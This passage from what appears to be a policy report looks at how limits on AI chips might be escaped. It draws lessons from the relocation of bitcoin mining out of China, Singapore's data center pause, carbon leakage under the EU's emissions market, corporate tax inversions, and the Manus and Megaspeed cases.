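| August 2021 | About 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022, the last map | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share had already dropped by almost 30 percentage points before the ban, because miners elsewhere were expanding faster. Most of the rise in the American share between April and August 2021 came from China's mining dropping out of the total. If China's 46% had vanished and nobody else had added a machine, the American share would have risen from 16.8% to 31%, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 15%.

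The absolute figures better show what moved. American miners had 26 EH/s in June 2021, 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. The worldwide hashrate fell by 38% in June, roughly China's share at the time, and regained about 20% over July and August as containers of machines arrived at their new sites. By late December it was almost back to its pre-ban level, and in February 2022 it set a record.

Bitcoin's design helped speed up this recovery. The network issues new bitcoins at a nearly fixed rate, however many machines compete for them. When 38% of the computing power disappeared, each remaining machine could expect to earn about 60% more bitcoins once the puzzle's difficulty adjusted. Miners outside China therefore had a strong reason to plug in more machines, whether used ones from China or new ones from a factory.

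The miners were also used to moving. Before the ban, many hauled their machines across China twice a year, to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season and back to Xinjiang in the dry season. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% over the rainy season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%.

### How the index locates miners, and why China came back

Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power (hashrate) and share the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that a few pools locate miners by their internet addresses and send the center a breakdown by country. The center then assumes that the rest of the network has the same distribution. Its sample has covered only 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate, mostly from pools formerly headquartered in China.

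Internet addresses don't always show where miners are, because some miners connect through virtual private networks or proxy servers that make them appear to be in another country. In August 2021 the map placed more than 9% of the world's mining in Ireland and Germany, where the researchers knew of no significant mining. Miners normally have a reason to use nearby servers, because a slower connection can reduce their rewards, but the ban gave miners in China a much stronger reason to hide their location.

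China's reported share of bitcoin mining went from zero in August to 22% in September. Miners could hardly have found or built that many secret sites in a month. Cambridge's researchers think many miners in China never stopped, but posed as foreign miners at first and then switched to proxies inside China as the risk seemed to fade. The miners avoided detection by using off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

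Nobody knows exactly how much bitcoin mining left China. In May 2021 China had 70.9 EH/s, or 44% of the total, according to Cambridge figures in *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021). Other countries had about 90 EH/s then and about 121 EH/s by August. That increase was about 43% of the reported reduction in China. But some of the machines reported abroad were still in China, so the increase abroad and the reduction in China were both smaller than reported.

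The same calculation for January 2022 gives more than 180%, because mining abroad had grown by 58 EH/s while Chinese mining had shrunk by only 31 EH/s. The ban can't have caused all of that growth, because the price of bitcoin passed $65,000 in November 2021 and miners would have bought more machines even without the ban.

Newer estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor. It combines pool data with machine sales and the spread of mining software, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), so its figures aren't strictly comparable with Cambridge's. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) puts China third in mid-2026 with 12.2% of the world's hashrate, behind the United States (36.7%) and Russia (17.2%). China's 115 EH/s is more than it had before the ban, although newer machines do much more work with the same electricity.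 The South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) attributes the recovery to cheap power and a data center boom in some provinces.

Enforcement still has some effect. Bitcoin mining in China fell by about 13% in one quarter after authorities shut down sites in Xinjiang in December 2025. Philpot thinks the operators mostly relocated rather than quit.

A host rule for chips would face the same measurement problem if it relied on owners' reports, which would become less reliable once the rule attached consequences to them. Large AI training sites are harder to hide than scattered mining machines, but small clusters that only run finished models might be just as easy to hide.

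### Kazakhstan after the miners arrived

Kazakhstan was among the nearest places with cheap electricity, and machines arrived from China by road and air. Mellerud's *Bitcoin Mining Around the World* reports that the country's mining capacity rose from 500 MW in January 2021 to 1,500 MW in October. Besides China's ban, it attributes the growth to electricity prices that the government held at two to three cents per kilowatt-hour, tax breaks for technology companies, and American and European miners looking for somewhere to put their machines quickly.

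Electricity use grew by 8% between January and October 2021, four times the usual annual rate, and the country, which had long exported power, ran short. In September the grid operator began cutting supplies to miners in the south. In January 2022 mass protests broke out over fuel prices, living standards and corruption, and within weeks the government had in effect cut miners off from the national grid.

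Almost all the foreign miners left, some for the United States or Russia and some back to China. Others abandoned their equipment. Enegix, which owned the country's largest mine, stayed but ran it only at night and on weekends, using expensive electricity from Russia. By 2023 Kazakhstan's mining capacity was down to 400 MW.

A law passed that year let mining continue under strict conditions. Miners need a license, can buy grid power only within a quota, and pay a special tax that brings the price of that power to at least about 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Since January 2025 they have also had to sell at least 75% of their bitcoins on exchanges licensed in Kazakhstan, according to Morgan Lewis' *Kazakhstan Introduces New Regulation of Digital Assets* (2023). By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had about 1.6% of the world's mining and had dropped out of the top ten, though its government had just signed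 a decree with new tax exemptions.

The Kazakh government had little reason to protect the industry. Foreigners owned many of the machines, and most of the proceeds went abroad because miners had no legal way to exchange bitcoins for money in Kazakhstan. A non-member that hosted foreign companies' AI chips might likewise decide that it was giving up scarce electricity for other countries' profits. A company planning to escape a cap would have to consider how long its new host would be willing to keep hosting its chips.

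### Singapore's pause on new data centers

In 2019, Singapore's government told the industry that it was temporarily stopping the growth of data centers. The pause applied only to new data centers, so companies could keep using the ones they had. The Economic Development Board (EDB) explained that data centers use a lot of land, water and energy and add to carbon emissions.

Singapore began accepting applications again in July 2022, but under tight conditions. Three months earlier, Global Compliance News' *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres* (2022) had reported that the proposed terms allowed no more than three projects, each between 10 and 30 MW, with a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower. Power usage effectiveness is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers, so a site at 1.3 uses 30% extra for cooling and other overheads.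 The official criteria in IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) also required the top grade of Singapore's green building certificate.

The pause officially ended in 2022, but in practice Singapore replaced it with a small quota. In 2023 the government awarded 80 MW in total to four applicants, slightly more winners than it had first proposed. They included Equinix and a consortium of ByteDance and the Australian operator AirTrunk, according to JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*. The government later promised at least 300 MW more. It opened a second round, for 200 MW, on December 1, 2025, according to Mallesons' *Singapore Launches 200MW Data Centre Call for Application (DC-CFA2)*. Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres* gives March 2026 as the deadline.

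### The growth of Johor and Batam

Johor had about 10 MW of data center capacity in 2021, according to JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* (2025). By January 2025 it had almost 400 MW in operation, compared with 1,072 MW in Singapore, according to DC Byte (2025), a company that tracks data centers. But Johor had just over 5,000 MW under construction or committed, compared with 445 MW in Singapore, BeBeez reports.

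Growth on Batam, also near Singapore, started later. Oracle has opened a cloud region there, according to DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI* (2025). W.Media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI* likens Batam to Johor in its first years of growth. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* reports that Firmus plans a 360 MW AI data center on the island. That would be nearly as large as all of Johor's operating capacity at the start of 2025.

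Singapore's pause can't explain all of Johor's growth. Even if the pause kept 500 MW out of Singapore, more than six times the 80 MW the government approved in 2023, Johor's planned capacity in early 2025 would still have been ten times the amount kept out. Much of the building in Johor also started after Singapore had reopened applications, although the 80 MW it approved did little to relieve the shortage.

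JLL attributes Johor's data center growth to its location, lower costs and support from the Malaysian government. Singapore was the second most expensive place in the world to build a data center in 2025, at $14.53 per watt, so some companies would have considered Johor even if Singapore had not paused new data centers. Malaysia runs an office to help operators enter the market, and Mallesons' *Can the data centre goldrush go green* describes the special economic zone that Johor and Singapore agreed to set up in 2024. Chinese companies' demand for rented chips was another factor. Development was also growing across Asia Pacific, where almost 13,000 MW of new projects were announced in the first half of 2025, 160% more than a year earlier, according to The Star's *Low data centre vacancy in Johor even as capacity doubles* (2025).

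The pause probably mattered most at the beginning, when it gave operators in Singapore a reason to try Johor, which then had hardly any data centers. By 2026 Johor had 1,500 MW under construction, and JLL's Sum Chun Kit, quoted in NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026*, said it had "clearly moved beyond being a spillover market". If that is right, Singapore couldn't bring the industry back just by lifting its limit. Singapore kept its network hub and the services that need very fast responses.

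Epoch AI's record of the Nusajaya site in Johor shows how quickly a new site can add chips. Workers began clearing land in June 2023, and by December 2024 two buildings were running, with about 34,000 H100-equivalents. By January 2026 the site had 282,000, about eight times as many, and it now has 584,000.

### Carbon leakage and how economists measure it

Economists have studied relocation most closely in climate policy, where they call it carbon leakage. To calculate a leakage rate, they have to compare emissions both inside and outside the area a policy covers with what those emissions would have been without the policy.

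A carbon charge's leakage rate is the rise in foreign emissions it causes divided by the fall in domestic emissions it causes, so both have to be measured against what would have happened without the charge. Suppose the EU starts charging steelmakers for carbon. Their emissions fall from 100 million to 80 million tonnes a year, while steel emissions in the rest of the world rise from 500 million to 510 million. Suppose also that, without the charge, European emissions would have fallen to 90 million because of weak demand, and foreign emissions would have risen to 508 million because Asia was building more. The charge then cut European emissions by 10 million tonnes and raised foreign emissions by 2 million, so the leakage rate is 20% and the world's emissions are 8 million tonnes lower. Comparing emissions before and after the charge would instead give a leakage rate of 50%, because foreign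 emissions rose by 10 million tonnes while European emissions fell by 20 million.

At a rate of 100%, the policy moves emissions without reducing them. The rate can exceed 100% if production moves to dirtier factories. The bitcoin figure of more than 180% compares mining before and after the ban, so unlike this rate, it includes growth that would have happened anyway.

Leakage can occur without any factory moving. European steelmakers may lose sales to foreign rivals with spare capacity, or Europe may burn less coal and gas, which lowers world fuel prices and leads other countries to burn more. A cap on chips could have a similar effect under either a host rule or an owner rule, because if members bought fewer chips, manufacturers would have more to sell to non-members, perhaps at lower prices.

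### Forecasts and results under the EU's carbon market

The EU has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005. Companies must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can trade allowances. Of the three limits, this is the only one with an observable shadow price, which is the market price of an allowance.

Economic models predicted moderate leakage from carbon pricing. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined the results of 25 studies. Without a charge on imports, the forecasts mostly ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. Some models gave far higher figures. Babiker's *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (2005) found that leakage could reach 130% if energy-intensive industries relocated on a large scale.

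Studies of what companies actually did have found much less movement of emissions abroad. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) examined trade in manufactured goods and the carbon emitted in making them. It found no detectable shift toward imports in industries with higher costs from the carbon market. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) compared multinationals' emissions in Europe with their emissions elsewhere between 2007 and 2014. It found no sign that the companies had moved emissions out of Europe, though they already had foreign sites and could have done so fairly easily.

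These results make leakage rates near the top of the forecasts unlikely for those years, but they don't prove that leakage was zero. A small effect is hard to detect when energy prices, wages and demand are changing too, and the 2008 financial crisis falls in the middle of the period.

The effect was small partly because companies got most of their allowances free. European governments generally stopped giving free allowances to plants that closed, so a company had to keep its plant open to keep receiving them. Without that rule, free allowances would in theory not have discouraged a company from leaving, because it could have closed its plant and sold them. Free permits for chips would likewise discourage a company from moving its chips abroad only if it lost the permits by doing so.

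Allowances were also cheap, seldom above €30 before 2020 and below €10 for much of the 2010s. Making a tonne of steel in a blast furnace releases roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a steelmaker had to buy every allowance at €7, the cost of making a tonne of steel that sells for €600 would rise by €14, or about 2% of the selling price. At €80, a level the price passed in 2022, it would rise by €160, or 27%. The studies above cover the cheap years, so they provide little evidence of how industry would react to the higher price without free allowances.

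Heavy industrial plants are also hard to move. A blast furnace or cement kiln can run for decades, and its owner can't ship it abroad when the carbon price rises. Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, tested whether German companies under the carbon market invested more outside the EU. On average they didn't, but a small group did, mostly in industries such as machinery, which use less energy and can move production more easily. Steelmakers faced the same carbon market, which suggests that mobility mattered more than the size of the carbon bill.

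### The EU's charge at the border

Free allowances helped keep leakage low, but the EU plans to phase them out for some heavy industries by 2034. It is replacing them with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026, the charge has applied to steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon emitted in making these goods, at a price tied to that of the EU's own allowances. They can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. The charge starts small and grows as European producers lose their free allowances.

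A steelmaker that moves from Germany to a country with no carbon price therefore still pays for the carbon in any steel it sells in the EU. In the forecasts that Branger and Quirion combined, a border charge cut average leakage from 14% to 6%. Some leakage remains because the charge doesn't cover steel sold outside the EU. A foreign producer can also send its cleanest steel to the EU and sell the rest elsewhere.

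For chips, the equivalent would be a charge on computing services that members buy from data centers in non-member countries. The charge would reduce the profit on an AI service sold from a non-member country to customers in a member country. It would not affect a model trained in a non-member country for use there, and AI companies could serve members from capped chips and everyone else from uncapped ones.

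### Why some activity moved and some didn't

The three limits differ in how easily equipment could move, how much it cost to stay, and whether other countries would take the activity.

| Limit | Could equipment move? | Cost of staying | Other hosts | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's mining ban | Yes, in shipping containers | Loss of all legal income from mining | Several, though Kazakhstan soon restricted miners | Much of the mining, mostly within about six months |
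| Singapore's pause | Existing sites stayed, but developers could build elsewhere | Nothing for existing sites; almost no permission for new ones | Johor, then Batam | New construction, over several years |
| EU carbon market | Hardly | A small part of the price of steel in the years studied, before free allowances | Many countries with no carbon price | Little that researchers could detect |

Because all three conditions vary at once, the table can't show how much each one contributed. Miners moved between Xinjiang and Sichuan every year just to save on electricity, with no ban in force, so a modest difference in cost can be enough to prompt a move when equipment is easy to transport. The German companies in Koch and Basse Mama's study suggest the same thing. The availability of other hosts seems less decisive on its own, since European steelmakers had plenty of countries to choose from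 and still stayed.

### Installed AI chips and new orders

AI chips already in use are harder to move than bitcoin machines, even though a server is small and very valuable for its weight. A bitcoin machine needs little more than power, a fan and an internet connection, whereas a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Training a large model also requires fast connections among thousands of chips. To move them, the owner needs a finished data center at the destination and, under current American rules, may need an export license too.

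Lost income is another obstacle to moving installed chips. At the rents of $2 to $3 an hour quoted for the worked example, an H100 that stands idle for three months loses about $4,400 to $6,600, or $2,200 to $3,300 a year if it has two years of useful life left. The shadow price would then have to reach $2,700 to $3,800 a year, before any shipping costs, to justify moving an installed chip from A to B, compared with $500 for a new chip. The $2,000 that the example allows for the whole move would cover only four to six weeks of lost rent.

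Under a moderate cap, installed chips would therefore tend to stay where they are, like European steel plants, rather than move abroad like bitcoin machines. A ban or a very tight cap could change that, because the owner of a chip that can't legally earn anything at home gives up no legal income while it spends three months in transit. Even then, the chips would need a destination with enough power. A million H100-equivalents would draw about 800 MW at the Abilene site's rate of power use per chip, and Kazakhstan's grid couldn't cope when miners added 1,000 MW in 2021.

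New orders are closer to the Singapore case. A company that hasn't installed its chips can send them wherever it has a building with power, without shutting down any running machines. That makes a new site slow to start but quick to fill, as at Nusajaya. The effect on the total could be large within a few years, because companies replace AI chips every three to six years and are still adding to their stock. If the world's stock doubled in the year after a host rule took effect, companies would have chosen sites for half of it under the new rule, even if they never moved an existing chip.

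The supply of powered sites outside the caps would then limit how fast chips could move there. Johor is already short of grid capacity and water. Former mining sites could add to the supply because they already have land and a power connection. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, and that some expect to earn most of their 2026 revenue from work other than mining. Paraguay, Oman and Ethiopia each host between 2% and 5% of the world's bitcoin mining. If they stayed outside the caps, a company might be able to convert a mine there sooner than it could build a data center from scratch, although it would still have to install cooling and fast network connections.

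## Companies that change nationality

The limits on mining, data centers and carbon applied to places, so companies could escape them only by putting equipment elsewhere. If chips are counted by owner, a company can leave its chips where they are and change its nationality instead. Dozens of American companies have changed nationality to pay less tax, and the US government spent more than a decade trying to stop them.

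### Corporate inversions

In a corporate inversion, an American company makes itself the subsidiary of a foreign company. This worked because American tax law treats a company as American if it is incorporated (legally registered) in the United States, regardless of where its managers work. Until 2018 the United States taxed American companies on their worldwide profits at 35%, though they could postpone the tax on most foreign profits by keeping the money abroad. After an inversion, the group could earn new foreign profits outside the American tax system. Its American business still owed US tax, but could reduce the bill by borrowing from the foreign parent and deducting the interest.

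Early inversions required little more than paperwork. A company set up a subsidiary in Bermuda, and its shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in the subsidiary. The manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand became a Bermudian company this way at the end of 2001 but kept running its business from New Jersey.

Congress responded to inversions in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code. Its effect depends on how much of the new parent the old company's shareholders own. If they own at least 80%, the United States taxes the new parent as an American company. If they own between 60% and 80%, the parent counts as foreign, but for ten years the old company can't use credits or losses to reduce the tax on certain gains from moving assets abroad. The section doesn't apply below 60%, or to groups with substantial business in the new home country, which since 2012 has meant having at least a quarter of their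 employees, pay, assets and income there.

A company that wanted to leave therefore needed a real foreign partner. If two companies merge by exchanging shares, the foreign one must be worth more than a quarter as much as the American one to bring the ownership figure below 80%, and more than two-thirds as much to bring it below 60%. Many companies found partners, and the Congressional Research Service counted 47 inversions in the decade to 2014, more than in the previous twenty years combined.

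The Treasury then tightened the rules three times without new legislation. The September 2014 rules made it harder for inverted companies to use cash held by their foreign subsidiaries. They also stopped companies from passing the ownership tests by merging with a partner that held large amounts of idle cash, or by shrinking the American company with large dividends before the merger. In November 2015 the Treasury restricted deals that put the new parent in a third country. In April 2016 it began to ignore, in the ownership tests, shares that a foreign company had issued to buy American companies in the previous three years.

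The April rule ended the largest inversion ever attempted, a $160 billion merger between the drug companies Pfizer and Allergan, which was legally based in Ireland. Pfizer's shareholders were to own about 56% of the combined company, below the 60% threshold. But Allergan had grown by buying American companies with its own shares, and the rule could exclude those shares from the calculation. Suppose the combined company had 100 shares, 56 of them held by Pfizer's shareholders. If the rule excluded 7 of the other 44, Pfizer's side would hold 56 of 93, just over 60%. If it excluded 30, Pfizer's side would hold 56 of 70, or 80%, and the new parent would count as American. The companies abandoned the merger two days after the Treasury announced the rule, and Pfizer paid Allergan $150 million for its expenses.

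New large inversions became rare after that. Some deals already under way went ahead, including the merger of Johnson Controls with Tyco, an Irish company, which left Johnson Controls' shareholders with about 56% of the combined company. It's hard to know how much of the decline came from the Treasury's rules, because in December 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate to 21% and exempted many foreign dividends. The tax cut came only 20 months after the April rule, and a large merger can take a year to arrange.

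In at least two cases, an American drug company dropped a planned inversion and was then bought by a foreign company. Salix gave up its inversion with an Italian company's Irish subsidiary in October 2014, after the first Treasury notice, and the Canadian company Valeant bought it the next year. Auxilium abandoned its merger with a Canadian partner that same month and sold itself to Endo, which had moved to Ireland through an inversion. Two cases are too few to show how common this was, and 2015 was a record year for mergers worldwide. But they show a limit of the ownership tests, which cover a company that leaves with the same shareholders but don't stop foreigners from buying it outright.

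### Would an AI company invert to escape a cap?

Pfizer planned to keep its main offices in New York, and Medtronic, a medical device maker that became Irish in 2015, still runs its business from Minnesota. If an owner rule counts chips by headquarters, and "headquarters" means the place where executives work, neither move would change the count. If it means the registered office, an inversion would shift all of the company's chips to another country's count in one day.

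For the largest owners, the saving would be small compared with the cost. In the worked example, a company with 2 million chips could save $600 million a year by leaving when the shadow price was $300. American shareholders usually owe tax on their gains when a company inverts. If that tax and the other costs came to 1% of the value of a $3 trillion company, they would equal fifty years of savings. Under a test like the American one, the company would also have to merge with a foreign company worth more than $750 billion, and few foreign companies are that large.

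A company that does little except own chips has more reason to leave. One worth $30 billion, with 300,000 chips, would save $90 million a year by leaving, so it would recover a moving cost of 1% of its value in a little over three years. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 discourages such a move, because a company that gave up its American nationality could lose its exemption from licenses in Southeast Asia and Brazil.

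Investors starting a new company can avoid all these costs by choosing a foreign home country from the start. The 60% and 80% tests wouldn't apply, because there would be no earlier American company whose shareholders could be compared with the new company's. Since the world's stock of chips is growing quickly, new foreign companies that own chips could shift the national totals even if no existing company moved.

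### Manus

The Chinese government has already stopped one AI company, Butterfly Effect, from completing a change of nationality. The company started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and it developed Manus, a service that does tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little human help. In the summer of 2025, Butterfly Effect became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Many Chinese companies have moved to Singapore to reduce their exposure to tension between China and the United States, a practice nicknamed "Singapore-washing".

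Meta announced on December 29, 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission announced that the country's foreign investment review office had prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to reverse it, according to the state-run Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. The office treated the purchase as foreign investment subject to Chinese review, although Manus had already closed its services in China and moved to Singapore.

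Reversing the deal was difficult because Meta had already built the technology into its systems and paid Manus's investors. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Beijing set a deadline of several weeks for restoring the Chinese assets and removing transferred data and technology from Meta's systems. Chinese investors, including Tencent, planned to cooperate. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the acquisition. It resumed independent operations under its founders on September 1 and was hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market a few weeks later, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback*.

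The case concerned software and expertise, and none of the reports suggests that Manus owned many chips. It still shows that a government with leverage over a company's investors, founders or assets can refuse to accept the company's departure. Beijing didn't publicly block the move to Singapore, and intervened only after an American buyer appeared.

Under a chip cap, a government might have less reason to object when a company moves its headquarters abroad. Suppose a company from A moves its headquarters to N but keeps its data centers and staff in A. Under an owner rule, A's chip count falls, but A keeps the jobs, the tax on local profits and the use of the chips. If A has reached its cap, its government might quietly welcome the move, so a treaty couldn't rely on the company's home country to prevent it.

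### Megaspeed

Manus changed its nationality publicly, but the nationality of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is disputed. Megaspeed registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to company filings described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Its sole owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023. Both companies list the same two Singapore citizens as their only officers.

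Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from nothing to $294 million. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports Bloomberg's calculation that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Bloomberg described Megaspeed as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

7Road is also the name of a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, says Megaspeed began when that company created an offshore unit in Singapore. In a letter announced in his office's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), US Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed and called it a spin-off of a Chinese government-owned company. Nvidia said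 in 2025 that Megaspeed's owners and managers were based outside China and that it had no Chinese shareholders, according to the Vietnamese site Soha's *Công ty dữ liệu bí ẩn này*. Both accounts could be true, because a company can begin as a Chinese subsidiary and later pass to owners elsewhere. The public filings, as reported, don't settle the question because they lead to Swiftdata, whose owners the reports don't name.

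Debt also links Megaspeed to China. In 2024 Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, lent money to Megaspeed through its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, according to the *Financial Times* report cited in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Speedmatrix, which had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year, pledged its entire business as collateral. Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips* cautions that the available records don't show whether Alibaba controlled Megaspeed's operations. The *New York Times* also reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL rejected a *Times* report that it had helped transfer American chips to China, and told Mustaffa that its services complied with local and US rules.

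American authorities opened an investigation in 2024 into possible export control violations. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list a month later, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Singapore's police are investigating suspected breaches of domestic law. International Business Times' *Megaspeed International* noted in early November 2026 that the allegations remained unproven and that no charges against the company had been made public.

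On November 23, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security added Megaspeed, its Indonesian and Thai subsidiaries, and four related companies (Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and MSFusion) to its Entity List. Companies on the list need a license for anything covered by US export rules, and the bureau will deny these companies' applications by default. The bureau cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't say any diversion occurred.

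Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and take an inventory of its chips. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to challenge the decision.

The bureau listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but the Malaysian government said it had no record of the company operating there. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) describes the company as an Indonesian subsidiary.

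The listing's practical effect is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that it would barely affect purchases of Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because the bureau left out a designation that extends its authority to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the newest chips, so the omission would matter mainly for less powerful ones.

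### Five tests of nationality

An owner rule needs a legal test of which country a company belongs to. The harder a test is to escape, the more private records an inspector generally needs to apply it.

| Test | What a company must change to escape | Records a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Its legal registration, usually by putting a new foreign company on top | An extract from the company register |
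| Headquarters | Where its executives and board work, or only its address if the definition is loose | Board minutes, office leases, payroll and tax filings |
| Ultimate parent | Which company holds the majority stake at the top of the chain | Shareholder registers for every company in the chain |
| Beneficial ownership | Which people ultimately own it | Identity records, trust deeds and agreements with nominees |
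| Effective control | Who can decide what happens to the company and its chips | Shareholder agreements, loan contracts, leases and management contracts |

Place of incorporation is the easiest test of a company's nationality to apply, but also the easiest to avoid. International investment treaties often rely on it, and *The Global Compute Cartel*, a post by karimalmansour, describes how companies have routed investments through Dutch or Luxembourg holding companies to gain those countries' treaty protections. The post contrasts this with American export controls, which can apply to a chip because of the technology used to design and make it, whoever owns it. A chipmaker therefore couldn't escape them just by moving its headquarters to Zurich. But technology can't determine which country a chip is counted under, because almost every advanced chip would then count as American.

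An owner rule based on the ultimate parent's headquarters combines two of the tests, much as the US chip controls of 2023 do. Under such a rule, Megaspeed belongs to Singapore unless a company elsewhere controls Swiftdata. The ultimate parent is easy to identify for a company like Microsoft, which trades on a stock exchange and has no parent, but much harder to identify for a private company whose chain of owners runs through a country with secret registers.

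A beneficial ownership test identifies the people who ultimately own a company. It could reveal who owns Swiftdata, but it works poorly for companies with millions of shareholders. Their shares trade every day, many through investment funds, so an American company could become mostly foreign-owned within a month without anyone planning it.

Alibaba's loan could matter only under the effective control test, and even then the loan alone wouldn't establish control. A lender with a claim on a company's assets can usually seize them only if the borrower defaults, although the contract may also let the lender veto sales, new debts or changes of management. An inspector would have to read the contract, which the companies would want to keep confidential.

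Any test based on shareholding needs a threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Affiliates Rule would extend Entity List restrictions to any company that is at least 50% owned by companies on the list, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Two listed companies with 25% each would bring a third company under the rule, while a single one with 49% would not. The drafters of a treaty would also have to decide how to treat chains of ownership. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean company that owns 60% of a Malaysian one, the Chinese company controls a majority at each step but has a claim to only 36% of the Malaysian company's value.

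The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended until January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the delay to a trade truce in which China suspended limits on exports of rare earth minerals. For now, the bureau has to name affiliates individually, as it did with Megaspeed's, so a new subsidiary wouldn't be on the list. Crowell & Moring notes that exporters must still watch for ownership links. If a government will suspend its own ownership test to settle a trade dispute, it might also suspend one in a treaty.

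### Selling the chips and renting them back

A company can also keep its nationality and give up only the title to its chips, through the sale and leaseback that cost $600 per chip per year in the worked example. Companies sometimes use such a sale to hide what is in effect a loan, so accountants have long had to decide whether the sale is real. Under American accounting standards, the company generally keeps the asset on its own books if it can buy the asset back at a fixed price, or if the lease covers most of the asset's remaining life, which accountants often take to mean at least 75%. A five-year lease, like the one xAI signed for its Nvidia chips, covers 83% of the life of a chip that lasts six years. An owner rule that used this test would count those chips as belonging to the company that rents them.

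A company could respond by signing a two-year lease, which covers only a third of the chip's life. The foreign owner would then charge more, because rents might fall before it finds another tenant. The test would therefore make avoidance more expensive without preventing it. It would also give companies a reason to hide promises to renew, so inspectors would need to see side letters as well as the lease.

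In joint ventures, a small change in shareholding can also change which country a large number of chips is counted under. Suppose an American company and a fund from N own a venture with 100,000 chips. If the majority owner's country is assigned the whole count, reducing American ownership from 51% to 49% removes all 100,000 chips from the American count. At a shadow price of $500, selling that 2% of the venture would be worth $50 million a year. Dividing the chips in proportion to shareholding would reduce the change to 2,000 chips and the gain to $1 million. Exactly equal shares need a separate rule, because a threshold of "at least half" assigns the venture to both countries and "more than half" assigns it to neither.

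State investment funds are harder still, since they have no private beneficial owner and governments can divide their holdings among several funds. If one government's funds hold 30% and 25% of a company, neither has a majority, but together they own 55%. A fund may also promise to stay out of management, in which case even a majority stake gives it little say over how the company uses its chips. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI, but neither has become an Emirati company as a result. If such a fund owned chips directly, inspectors checking its country's count would need that government to provide records of its own property.

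## The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which counted by owner and by host

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited how many tanks, guns and other heavy weapons its members could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in Paris in November 1990. In 1999 the parties, by then 30 states, agreed on a revision that would have counted each tank toward both its owner's ceiling and a ceiling for the country where it stood, but the revision never took effect. Its drafters didn't need the tests of an owner's nationality that an owner rule for chips would require, because armies belong to states.

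### Limits on two alliances

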